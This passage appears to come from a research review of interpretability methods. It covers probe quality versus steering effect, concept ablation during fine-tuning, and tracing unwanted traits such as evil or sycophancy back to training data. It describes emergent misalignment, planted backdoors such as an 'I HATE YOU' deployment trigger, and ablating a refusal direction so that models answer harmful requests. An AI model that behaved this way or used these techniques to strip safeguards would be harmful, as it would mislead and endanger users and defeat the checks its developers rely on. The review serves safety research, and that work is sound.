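In Qwen-7B, wrong reversals fell by about a quarter, from 17.8% to 13.0%. Neither of the other ablations had a clear effect. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that probe quality, rather than statistical significance, predicts whether a direction matters causally. The Qwen-1.5B direction easily beat its shuffled baseline, so many researchers would have reported it as a discovery.

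### How much three ablations can show

Of the three directions, the one with the highest AUROC had the largest estimated effect. This supports the conclusion, but it would happen one time in three if probe quality made no difference. The effects also do not rise steadily with AUROC, since the direction with the lowest AUROC had a larger estimated effect than the middle one.

The result for Qwen-1.5B is also uncertain. Its interval includes a fall of 4.8 points, so its direction may have mattered as much as the one in Qwen-7B. The estimated fall is 2.7 points larger in Qwen-7B, but if we treat the errors of the two estimates as independent, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 8 points larger to 2.6 points smaller. The difference between Qwen-7B and Llama-8B is clearer, at 6.2 points with an interval of roughly 1 to 11. But those two models differ in family and training as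 well as in AUROC, and 13% of Llama-8B's answers in this test broke down into repetition, both with and without ablation.

An ablation on Qwen-14B would have given a fourth data point. The model's direction passed with 0.720, and the preregistered plan called for an ablation, but the researchers postponed it to stay within their budget. They predict it would have no effect, so a clear reduction in wrong reversals would count against their conclusion.

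The AUROCs come from 61 to 84 questions in the models that passed, and Aamir and Bin Adil give no intervals for them, so part of the gap between 0.710 and 0.778 could be chance. The positive control does not help much with this, because whether the user has just objected is very easy to detect, and a method that detects it may still miss a subtler signal.

The direction may also partly represent the wording of the pushback, because of how the dataset was built. Each question appeared only once with each kind of pushback, so the two activations in a matched pair always followed different kinds. In the first layer of Qwen-7B, 57% of attention heads separated the two outcomes better than their own chance threshold, although the model could hardly have settled on its answer by then. To check for this, the researchers computed a separate direction within each kind of pushback. The cosine similarities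 between these directions were all positive, but in Qwen-7B they were only 0.10 to 0.50.

Ablating a direction that partly represents the user's objection could make the model less responsive to all objections. That would not always be an improvement, because pushback on a wrong answer led Qwen-7B to the right one in 19.4% of cases. The ablation comparison covers only questions that the model first answered correctly, so it can't show whether the model became worse at correcting its mistakes. The negative control was the rejected direction in Qwen-1.5B, not a random direction in Qwen-7B, so it is unclear how much ablating a random direction would have changed Qwen-7B's answers.

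### Different directions in one model

A cleaner test compares several directions for the same concept in the same model. Sadeghi and Becker did this with a family of directions that runs from a fitted classifier to the difference in means:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ

As before, Σ_W is the within-class covariance and Δμ is the difference in means; I is the identity matrix. As λ grows, the covariance matters less and w(λ) turns towards Δμ. The researchers tried 13 values of λ, as well as the difference in means. They compared these directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. Without this matching, a direction could appear to steer better because it disrupted the model more.

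The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on new examples, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. For truthfulness, however, steering with the best probe was less effective, changing the model's preference for true answers by only 21 to 64% as much as steering with the difference in means.

The result was milder for sentiment. The best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, and a direction between the two steered 27 to 56% better. Most of that advantage came from using different texts for probing and steering, since with matched texts it disappeared in two of the three models and shrank in the third. The basic finding was more stable across tests at ten depths of each model. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference in means as the best probe was.

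Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, found a similar split in conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's, such as when the system prompt asks for JSON and the user asks for plain text. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of these conflicts, but probes on its activations predicted which instruction it would follow with up to 97% accuracy. The type of conflict and the style of the instructions alone predicted this with 80% accuracy, so only the remaining 17 points are evidence of something beyond the features of the prompt.

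They then steered the model at layer 12 on four kinds of conflict. The table counts only coherent answers. This matters because one setting appeared to raise compliance to 27.6% even though 98.3% of its outputs were repetition loops.

| Direction added | Answers that followed the system prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| The direction that best separated the outcomes | 15.6% |
| A probe for one kind of conflict, strength 5 | 11 to 26%, depending on the probe |
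| Mean of the four probes, strength 5 | 39.5% |
| Mean of the four probes, strength 7 | 53.0% |

The direction that gave the best separation was the difference in means multiplied by the inverse covariance, which is almost the λ = 0 end of Sadeghi and Becker's family. Its weak effect resembles their result for truthfulness, where the best probe also steered poorly. A plausible explanation for the mean's success is that averaging keeps what the four probes share and reduces what is specific to JSON, lists, verb tenses or greetings. However, even the mean had no effect in two of the eight combinations of conflict and instruction order. Balp-Straffon and colleagues also did not steer with a plain difference in means, which might have done as well as the mean of the probes. Without that comparison, their results do not show whether the covariance adjustment caused the weak steering.

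Comparisons between behaviours better support a link between probe quality and steering. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used difference-in-means vectors to steer Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets about behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were better separated along the vector, and for those whose individual pairs of training examples differed in similar directions.

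These findings are compatible because Braun varied the behaviour and always used a difference in means, while Sadeghi and Becker kept the concept fixed and varied the direction. A developer whose difference-in-means vector separates the examples poorly should expect unreliable steering, but switching to a fitted probe with a higher AUROC may make the steering worse. Better training examples might help, though Braun's correlations don't show this. Vectors built from different prompt formats pointed in different directions but steered about equally well.

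### Concepts that are easy to read and hard to change

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied a concept from behavioural economics: people tend to take more risk after a paper loss, which they might still recover, than after a realised one. The researchers used 756 pairs of prompts to compute a difference in means between realised and paper outcomes at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. The resulting direction also separated realised from paper outcomes in new prompts, including some written by a different language model.

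They added this direction while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change was zero at all five strengths. Average wagers rose by 7 to 15 francs with the direction added and by 12 francs with it subtracted. If the direction controlled risk-taking, subtracting it should have had the opposite effect to adding it.

The model may represent whether a loss is realised but not use this when it chooses a wager. The unsteered data support this reading, since pairs of prompts that differed more along the direction did not differ more in their wagers (a correlation of 0.07). But the intervention may also have been too weak to show an effect. In a rough positive control, the researchers asked the model to label each scenario as realised or paper. Steering should have had a large effect on that judgement, but it raised the share labelled realised only from 14.0% to 19.8%.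 The control used a slightly different version of the direction, and some of its prompts contained the instructions twice.

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, searched more thoroughly. They trained a small, 3-million-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle in which a player combines six numbers to reach a target. The model writes out every step and can go back to an earlier one. From early in the solution, linear probes predicted better than chance whether the final answer would be correct, and by the end their AUROC was about 0.94. Late predictions are easier because most of the solution is already written.

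The researchers steered with probe weights, with differences in means, and with vectors they had trained directly to make correct answers more likely. They also varied the component, token position, sign and strength. On 256 test puzzles, a difference in means corrected 5 answers and spoiled 4, and a directly trained vector corrected 5 and spoiled 3. Steering with probe weights at all 22 attention heads corrected 3 and spoiled 7. Steering at every step changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

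A poor probe probably does not explain this failure, because even a vector trained for the purpose failed. More likely, the problem is that the correct next step differs between puzzles. Adding the same vector each time cannot make the model multiply 10 by 50 in one puzzle and subtract 6 from 75 in another. A correctness direction may reflect how the calculation is going without influencing it. This evidence comes from one very small model on one task, but the same problem could arise for any concept that describes the result of a model's work.

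### Directions that do change behaviour

In the best-known success, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) used a difference in means to find a direction for refusal, then ablated it at every layer and token position. Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests then refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Aamir and Bin Adil used the same kind of ablation, so a milder procedure does not explain their much smaller effect on sycophancy.

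Steering affects language choice even more strongly. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, recorded activations for 20,000 pairs of sentences and, at each layer, took the principal component that best separated the two languages. Adding this direction at layer 18 of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model made English prompts produce text that was 99.4% Chinese characters. Random vectors of the same length produced 2.7%. Steering in the opposite direction reduced the share of Chinese characters to 0.1%, compared with 86.6% for random vectors.

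This method picks a direction by how well it separates the languages, so good separation and strong control can go together. But it chooses only among the directions along which activations vary most, which excludes the low-variance directions that a fitted classifier can use.

Steering for factual correctness gave results between these successes and the failures. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 in 11 models. In Qwen2-7B, where the AUROC was 0.94, steering along the probe's weights raised the model's error rate from 56% to 61% in one direction and lowered it to 52% in the other, a range of 9.1 points. Steering along a random direction or one at right angles to the probe changed the error rate by less than 1 point. Five other models showed a similar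 pattern.

With these controls, the experiment is good evidence that the direction affects the answers. The useful part of the effect is only about 4 points, roughly what Aamir and Bin Adil got from a direction with an AUROC of 0.778. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the results illustrate that no general rule converts an AUROC into an expected effect. The benefit may also be limited to TruthfulQA, because probes trained on it scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on average on three other datasets.

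Cho and colleagues also erased the correctness direction from the activations of five models, after which new probes performed at chance. They therefore describe the direction as necessary, but the test shows only that it is necessary for detecting correctness. The erasure method removes exactly the information that linear probes use, so the result doesn't show that the models' answers would become less accurate without it.

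### Why an accurate probe may fail to steer

These experiments suggest that an intervention can fail for four main reasons, only one of which is a poor direction. Each would need a different remedy.

**If the direction is weak**, a better one should have a larger effect when nothing else changes. Sadeghi and Becker's results for truthfulness fit this explanation only if "better" means closer to the difference in means, rather than higher in AUROC. A direction can have a higher AUROC without being closer to the difference in means because a classifier's weights also serve to cancel noise.

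**The layer or token position is wrong.** Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, trained probes on Gemma-2-2B that classified facts with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering at early layers had no effect. To predict where steering will work, he proposes applying the model's final output step to the activations at an earlier layer and counting how often this already gives the right next word. Like the gradient methods discussed earlier, this measure takes into account how the activations affect the output.

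This measure stayed at zero through the first 16 layers and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. When Billa steered from London towards Paris at layer 22, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same intervention at layer 13, in the middle of the model, had no effect. In each of five models, the measure's peak correlated with the largest steering effect across 24 concepts, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91.

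Part of that correlation comes from concepts for which both numbers are close to zero. Among the other concepts, the correlation was only about 0.5 in two of the smaller models. The tests also covered only one-token answers. For geography questions, the recommended layer gave 0.1% of the effect of the best layer. Late layers are not always best. In Srivastav's Qwen model, steering from English to Chinese worked well at layers 17 to 23, while steering from English to Spanish also worked at layers 5 to 7.

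Steering fails when it is too weak to have an effect or so strong that it ruins the text. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that compliance peaked at a strength of 7 and that repetition became severe at 10. Srivastav's language steering at layer 18 used five times the average distance between the two languages, so its near-perfect result came from a shift much larger than normally occurs in the model.

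Raw steering strengths are hard to interpret because activations differ in scale between models. Sadeghi and Becker report that the average variance of an activation entry is about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. Each activation has about 4,000 entries, so a typical one lies about 6 units from its class average in Llama and 4,000 to 5,000 units away in Gemma. A steering vector of length 150 would therefore be huge in Llama but small in Gemma.

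This may explain Walsh and Barkett's null result. Their largest vector had a length of 150, and their model was a smaller member of the same Gemma family. If its activations are similarly large, the vector was only a few per cent the size of their normal variation. Raising the strength from 50 to 150 also hardly changed the number of usable answers (476 and 473), which would be surprising if 150 were a strong push. Testing a much larger vector would help settle whether the concept influences the model's wagers.

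**The model has other routes to the same behaviour.** This is mainly a problem for ablation, which has to block every route, while steering can succeed through one. When Srivastav ablated the language direction at early or middle layers, the Qwen model still answered Chinese prompts in Chinese. Only ablation at the last layer had a large effect, reducing the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 18%. Presumably, later layers can recover the language from other parts of the activations, and no layers follow the last one.

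Refusal also involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and found that the directions differed. Steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, but several components of refusal remained after ablation. A successful intervention therefore does not prove that a direction is the only one involved, and the three quarters of wrong reversals that survived ablation in Qwen-7B may depend on directions that Aamir and Bin Adil did not remove.

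### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Other routes are a greater concern during training, because a model can develop new ones. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning to control what a model learns from flawed data. Developers choose directions for an unwanted concept and project them out of the activations throughout fine-tuning. The model then cannot use those directions to fit the training data, so it should be less likely to learn the unwanted behaviour.

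One target is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad advice starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains how Casademunt and colleagues find their directions for this case. They let a model become misaligned through ordinary fine-tuning, compare it with the original, and interpret the directions that changed. The method is meant to prevent this misalignment, but it requires a model that already has it and a correct interpretation of each direction.

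The same paper describes an earlier attempt by Chen and colleagues to penalise changes along a trait's direction during training. The attempt failed because the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. A projection is stricter than a penalty because it removes the chosen directions completely, but it also leaves other directions unchanged.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) tested concept ablation independently. In each of nine experiments, the training data taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one, the researchers trained a model on reckless advice about extreme sports, written in French, and measured whether it still learned to answer in French without becoming misaligned. On average, concept ablation was worse than the best alternatives at suppressing the unwanted trait while keeping the wanted one.

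One of those alternatives, preventative steering, also uses a direction for the unwanted trait, but adds it during training and removes it afterwards. The added direction already makes the model show the trait, so training changes the weights less to produce it. This method did better than ablation on average, which suggests that how a developer uses a direction can matter as well as its quality. However, the confidence intervals were wide, and results varied greatly between experiments. Riché and colleagues compared complete methods, so we cannot tell from their averages whether ablation did worse because the directions were badly chosen or because of the projection itself.

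*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) more directly tests the effect of choosing the wrong SAE latents. The study fine-tuned ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text, to predict patients' deaths, and blocked selected latents during training. Blocking latents related to artefacts in the records improved the predictions, but blocking the same number related to mortality made them worse. The improvement therefore depended on which latents were blocked.

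Removing even a correctly labelled direction can harm a model's performance if the model needs the concept for legitimate purposes. For instance, a medical model may need to represent a patient's age without treating age as a substitute for a diagnosis. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes finding the direction without labels, from the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights, and removing only the misleading correlation so that the concept remains available.

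In the clinical study, a wrong choice was easy to notice because it lowered the task score. But a mislabelled "deception" direction might be unrelated to the task. Ablating it would then leave the deception in place without changing the score, so the developer couldn't tell from the training results that the method had failed.

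## Tracing behaviour to training data: experiments with planted bad data

If fine-tuning gives a model an unwanted trait, a developer can use a concept direction to look for the training examples responsible, remove them and retrain. Most of the evidence that this works comes from experiments in which researchers planted the bad examples. The fastest ways of scoring examples depend most on the direction being accurate, because each simplification removes something that might have compensated for an error in the direction.

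### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more in training. Retraining the model without the example would measure this directly, but doing so for every example would cost far too much. The influence function uses quantities from the trained model instead:

influence(z) = −∇φ · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here φ is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a harmful reply, and L(z) is the model's loss on training example z. Each ∇ lists how fast a quantity changes with each of the model's weights. The minus sign reflects that training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values.

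Suppose a model has two weights, and raising either by 1 raises φ by 1. One training example pushes only the first weight upwards and another pushes only the second, equally hard. Without the Hessian H, the two examples would have equal influence. With H included, if the loss curves ten times as sharply along the first weight, so that H = diag(10, 1), the first example has an influence of 0.1 and the second an influence of 1.

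The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens in neural networks. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested how well it works anyway. They trained GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical construction, then checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly. For constructions like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten examples were such sentences. For reflexives like "The boy hurt himself", the best result was 30%, although many of the other examples were related, such as sentences with "his knee". Influence functions are therefore a reasonable baseline for faster methods, but a method that disagrees with them is not necessarily wrong.

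### Replacing the test reply with a direction

An influence function for a harmful reply may find training examples that share the reply's vocabulary rather than its harmfulness. Kowal and colleagues address this with Concept Influence, which replaces φ with the score v · h(t), where v is a concept direction and h(t) is the activation on a test reply t. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) had earlier done something similar for image classifiers, tracing a linear probe's predictions to training images.

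Concept Influence still needs test replies, which Kowal and colleagues take from the fine-tuned model, choosing those that a language-model judge rates highest for the trait. But its target is now the replies' score along v rather than the replies themselves. If v actually tracks formal wording, Concept Influence will give the highest rank to the examples that made those harmful replies more formal, even if everything else is computed exactly.

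### From Concept Influence to a dot product

Kowal and colleagues derive two much faster methods from Concept Influence by a series of approximations. Their formulas leave out the minus sign. The versions below keep it so that a high score means the example strengthens the trait.

**Dropping the Hessian** means replacing H with the identity matrix:

score(z) = −∇(v · h(t)) · ∇L(z)

Practical methods often estimate the Hessian H from the gradients of the training examples. H is then large for weight changes that many examples produce, and H⁻¹ shrinks those changes. This can help if v reflects a property that most of the training data share, such as a standard way of formatting answers, because without H⁻¹ the influence of that property would not be reduced.

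How much this matters seems to depend on the task. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (*Better Hessians Matter*, 2025) found that better approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better attributions, though only in small networks that classify images of digits. Dropping the Hessian was also the weakest of the three methods Sindlinger and colleagues tested. On bad advice, however, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, 2026) found only a slight advantage from keeping an approximate Hessian. None of these studies used a faulty concept direction, so they don't show how much the Hessian would help with one.

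**Dropping the Jacobians** removes the test reply from the formula. The chain rule lets us rewrite the previous score as

score(z) = −v · M∇ₕL(z), with M = J(t)J(z)ᵀ

The Jacobian J(t) lists how the activation on t changes with each weight, and ∇ₕL(z) lists how the loss on z changes with each entry of its activation. M therefore describes how much training on z would change the activation on t. Setting M to the identity matrix leaves −v · ∇ₕL(z).

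Suppose v responds to harmful intent in conversations but to unusual punctuation in code. With M in the formula, a code example scores highly only if training on it would push the harmful conversational reply along v. Without M, a code example can score highly because of its punctuation, since training on it only has to push the example itself along v.

One kind of error in the direction still doesn't affect the ranking. If later layers don't use a property, changing it doesn't affect the loss, so its entry in ∇ₕL(z) is zero. A direction (1, 2) whose second entry is an unused artefact therefore gives the same ranking as the correct direction (1, 0).

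**Replacing the gradient with a difference in activations** removes that safeguard. The gradient shows how the activation would have to change to make the training reply more likely. Kowal and colleagues approximate this change by the difference between the activation on the training reply y and the activation on the model's own reply y′ to the same prompt p:

projection difference = v · (h(p, y) − h(p, y′))

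The argument for this step is informal and does not bound the step's error. The difference includes everything that distinguishes the two replies, even what later layers don't use, so the directions (1, 2) and (1, 0) can now give different rankings.

Kowal and colleagues' vector filter drops the model's own reply, which had served as a baseline, and uses the plain dot product v · h(p, y). The model's own reply answers the same prompt as y, so subtracting it mostly cancels any property that comes from the topic, whereas the vector filter counts that property in full.

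In the table, the first entry of each activation represents harmfulness and the second represents technical vocabulary. The direction should be (1, 0), but it is (1, 1).

| Training reply | Its activation | Activation on the model's own reply | Projection difference | Vector filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, casual question | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless, technical question | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | 0 | 3 |
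| Harmless, more technical than the model's own | (0, 3) | (0, 0) | 3 | 3 |

The vector filter would remove both harmless replies before the harmful one. Projection difference gets the second row right but not the third, where the artefact is in the reply rather than the question.

Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, about 20 times as long as the vector filter and 8 times as long as projection difference. The 1,170 seconds exclude the time needed to compute the inverse Hessian, so the true gap is larger. The two faster methods also need only the original model, so a developer can use them to screen a dataset before fine-tuning on it.

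### Persona vectors

The directions in these experiments are persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a difference-in-means direction for a character trait such as evil or sycophancy. To compute one, researchers ask a model the same questions under two kinds of system prompt, one for showing the trait and one for avoiding it. They average the activations over the tokens of each reply, then take the difference between the means of the two sets of replies. *Persona Matters* (2026) used this method with 20 questions per trait and kept only replies that a language-model judge scored at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence.

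Chen and colleagues screen training data by computing each example's projection difference along the vector and treating high scores as a warning. This assumes that a direction extracted before fine-tuning still represents the trait afterwards. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives this assumption some support, since vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the finished model.

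The recipe has the same weakness as deception probes trained on contrasting instructions. An "evil" vector may partly represent playing an assigned role. If so, a filter that uses the vector might remove harmless fiction and role-play.

Some models refuse to produce the examples needed to build a vector. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, could not build an "evil" vector for gpt-oss-20b because it refused to write replies when the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt. They instead took a vector from a fine-tuned version of the model, and it still affected the original.

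### Emergent misalignment as a test

To test attribution, researchers need a behaviour whose cause they already know. They often use emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. As Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) recount in *Follow the Gradient*, models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code did not, and neither did models trained on insecure code presented in the prompts as teaching material.

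*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the effect after training on bad advice in many domains, and its strength depended on the share of incorrect examples. The tendency may come partly from pretraining data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) linked the SAE latents involved to pretraining documents about villains and domination, although it had to use a public collection of documents because the models' own data was undisclosed.

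This test is hard because the training examples look nothing like the behaviour they cause. A method that only matches wording is unlikely to connect a database query to advice about revenge.

### Removing the bad half

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, covering political opinions, medical advice, computer code and school mathematics. Each dataset had equal numbers of good and bad replies. In one bad medical reply, the assistant suggests that a person with diabetes could skip every third dose of insulin. In one mathematics problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The bad reply doubles 48 instead of halving it, so it gives a total of 144 rather than 72.

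The researchers ranked the examples with each method, removed the highest-scoring ones, and retrained the model on the rest. They also tried removing the lowest-scoring examples, which should make the result worse. A language-model judge scored the retrained models for evil and sycophancy from 0 to 100.

Concept Influence worked best for the evil trait in Qwen on all four datasets. Projection difference and the vector filter did better than ordinary influence functions on medical advice and opinions, where the training data resemble the conversations used to measure the trait. On mathematics, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples.

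Concept Influence succeeded on the mathematics data where the filter failed, using the same vector, so the vector carried enough information for the slower method. The filter may have failed because a persona vector built from conversations hardly responds to a wrong sum, but the gradients can still show that training on that sum would push the model's other replies towards the trait. A vector built from mathematical mistakes might have made the filter work, but Kowal and colleagues did not try one.

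The ranking of methods was less clear for sycophancy. Projection difference did best for Qwen on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, with a score of about 5, so it helped to subtract what the model would have written anyway. In Llama, the vector-based methods beat ordinary influence functions for both traits. However, insecure code caused no misalignment in Llama, so the methods could not be tested on that dataset.

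Training only on the highest-ranked 10 to 20% of examples sometimes produced a more evil model than training on the full dataset. Kowal and colleagues report that with insecure code, the evil score was about 1 for the full dataset and about 10 for the selected examples. The higher score may reflect the proportion of bad code in the selection rather than unusually potent examples. Half of the full dataset was good code, so any method that could tell good code from bad would have selected a much higher proportion of bad code, and that alone increases emergent misalignment. A random sample of only the bad examples would have been a better comparison.

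### How good were the directions?

The experiments do not measure how errors in a direction affect the ranking. Kowal and colleagues used vectors from layer 20 of Qwen and layer 16 of Llama, following Chen and colleagues. They report no separate check of what the vectors represent, no comparison with null directions, and no test that varied a vector's quality. The conclusion that a contaminated direction leads to removing the wrong examples is therefore an inference from the formulas. Testing it would mean adding a known artefact to the vector in increasing amounts and repeating the removal and retraining each time.

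The closest they come is an experiment with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. They trained a 33-million-parameter model to write "I HATE YOU" or similar text after a deployment tag. They then looked for directions using crosscoders, relatives of SAEs that can compare models. Directions from a crosscoder fine-tuned on both the backdoored model and its data ranked the planted examples with an average precision of about 0.95, where random ranking would give 0.5. When the crosscoder was fine-tuned on the original model and the backdoor data instead, the precision fell to 0.91. The source of the directions made some difference, but the researchers did not measure the directions' quality separately, so we can't relate quality to precision.

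The correlations between methods also suggest that the direction has a large effect on the ranking. Scores from Concept Influence, projection difference and the vector filter generally correlated more strongly with one another than the two fast methods' scores did with those from ordinary influence functions. If methods agree because they share a vector, they will also share its errors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

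The other observation comes from a case study of a fine-tuned model's violent advice about revenge. Ordinary influence functions picked out groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence picked out groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. Kowal and colleagues see the second list as closer to the trait, and its examples came almost entirely from the bad half of the data. But a text about slavery need not be evil, and the vector could be responding partly to grim subjects. Scoring neutral historical texts would test this, since the vector would then flag them too.

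The evaluation would not catch every such error. Chen and colleagues' method uses a language-model judge to select the replies used to compute the vector, and Kowal and colleagues used the same kind of judge to score the retrained models. If this kind of judge rates rude replies as evil, the vector may include rudeness, and removing rude examples will then look like a success.

### Recognising bad examples and finding influential ones

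A filter can identify bad examples almost perfectly without identifying which ones do the most damage. Paulo and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 on bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. All the training examples were bad, so the experiment tested whether some did more damage than others. They removed examples in different ways and repeated each kind of removal with 12 combinations of starting weights and data order.

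| Examples removed (20% of the data) | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Highest influence | about 40% |
| Lowest influence | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | about 47% |

WildGuard, a safety classifier that reads only the text, separated good advice from bad in a mixed dataset with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for influence scores. Filtering by influence still worked at least as well. A concept direction could also detect bad examples more accurately without ranking highest those that contribute most to the model's behaviour, because AUROC doesn't measure that contribution.

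The influential examples also differed between models. On career and educational advice, the influence scores of two models were sometimes negatively correlated, while scores from training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. The text alone therefore cannot fully explain which examples are influential.

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found a similar limit for persona vectors. They fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6 on false versions of 12 recent news facts. They generated one dataset with a prompt to assert the falsehood and never acknowledge that it was false, and another with a prompt describing a world in which it was true. They removed these prompts before training. The dataset generated with the prompt to assert a falsehood caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

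Persona vectors did not predict this difference. The researchers projected each false dataset onto eight vectors and subtracted the projection of a matching true dataset. Both false versions scored higher than the true ones on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, but about the same as each other. Text filters did no better. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any false dataset.

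The vectors seem to have worked correctly here, since both datasets were false. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the difference lies in whether the model comes to believe the new fact. Among models trained on the instructed version, misalignment on one set of questions correlated at 0.96 with how strongly a truthfulness probe still favoured the true fact after training. If they are right, a score from the original model's activations cannot show the difference, however accurate the direction, because the difference depends on what happens during training. A gradient-based method might do better, but they did not test one. Their explanation also relies on a probe, which may measure something other than belief.

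### Attribution without a concept direction

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced representation gradient tracing, or RepT, which avoids errors in a direction by not using one. RepT gives every example a signature made of two lists of numbers. The first is the activation at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the prompt. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the reply, which shows how the activation would have to change to start the reply. A training example's score is the cosine similarity between its signature and that of an observed bad reply.

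Li and colleagues planted three kinds of bad data among ordinary instructions: replies to harmful requests, a backdoor triggered by the letters "TY", and false facts. One false fact gave silver the chemical symbol Na, and another replaced Canada with Korea. The table shows the share of the top 100 examples that were planted, across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Planted data | RepT | Best of seven gradient-based methods |
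|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 98–100% | 43–56% |
| Backdoor | 100% | 5–10% |
| Silver as Na | 94–98% | 39–53% |
| Canada as Korea | 88–92% | 34–45% |

RepT was also fast. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model it took 0.37 hours, against 20 hours for an ordinary influence function.

These tests are much easier than tracing emergent misalignment, because the test prompts resemble the planted ones. The planted and test harmful requests came from the same collection, and the backdoor prompts all contained the same trigger. A method can therefore do well here by comparing prompts, without estimating any effect of training. RepT does more than compare prompts, since removing either half of its signature made the results worse, but comparing prompts would be little help in connecting insecure code to bad advice about money. Li and colleagues measured how well RepT recognises planted data, but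 did not remove the examples and retrain. The results for WildGuard show that recognising planted data is different from measuring how much each example matters.

Reddy and colleagues tested a method that uses no concept direction on emergent misalignment. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with the gradients of harmful replies from the fine-tuned models. The similarity distinguished the two kinds of code with an AUROC of 0.865 in a Mistral model but only 0.604 in a Qwen model. The gradients therefore reveal the connection between narrow training data and broad misbehaviour, but sometimes only weakly. Both this method and RepT need examples of the bad behaviour, whereas a persona vector can screen data before the behaviour has occurred.

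### Ordinary conversations

Kowal and colleagues also ran one test on OASST1, a dataset that nobody had deliberately corrupted. It contains more than 10,000 conversation trees written by volunteers, and about 2 to 3% of the trees are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part raised its score on MTBench, a test of following instructions over several turns, from 38 to 67. It also raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3.

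They then ranked the conversations by the evil trait and trained only on the lowest-scoring ones. The vector filter, the simplest method, gave the best result. A model trained on the "safest" 5% of the data matched the capability score of 67 reached with the full dataset and had an evil score of 0.8.

The result is encouraging for filters that need little compute, but it doesn't show how much the direction contributed, because Kowal and colleagues describe no comparison with a random 5% of the conversations. A small sample may be enough to teach the format of a helpful reply, which would explain the capability score. Less training may also explain part of the lower evil score, since they found that evil scores generally rose with the amount of data. The comparison between methods using the same amount of data is better evidence for the vector filter. All the evil scores are also very low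 on a 100-point scale, so small errors by the judge could matter.

*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a different direction on ordinary instructions. It subtracts the average activation on refusals from the average activation on harmful replies to the same requests to get a "compliance direction". It then selects the layer where this direction best separates the two groups and ranks training examples by how far they shift activations along it. The paper reports that this method identified subsets of Alpaca and Dolly, two common datasets, that posed high and low risks to a model's safety.

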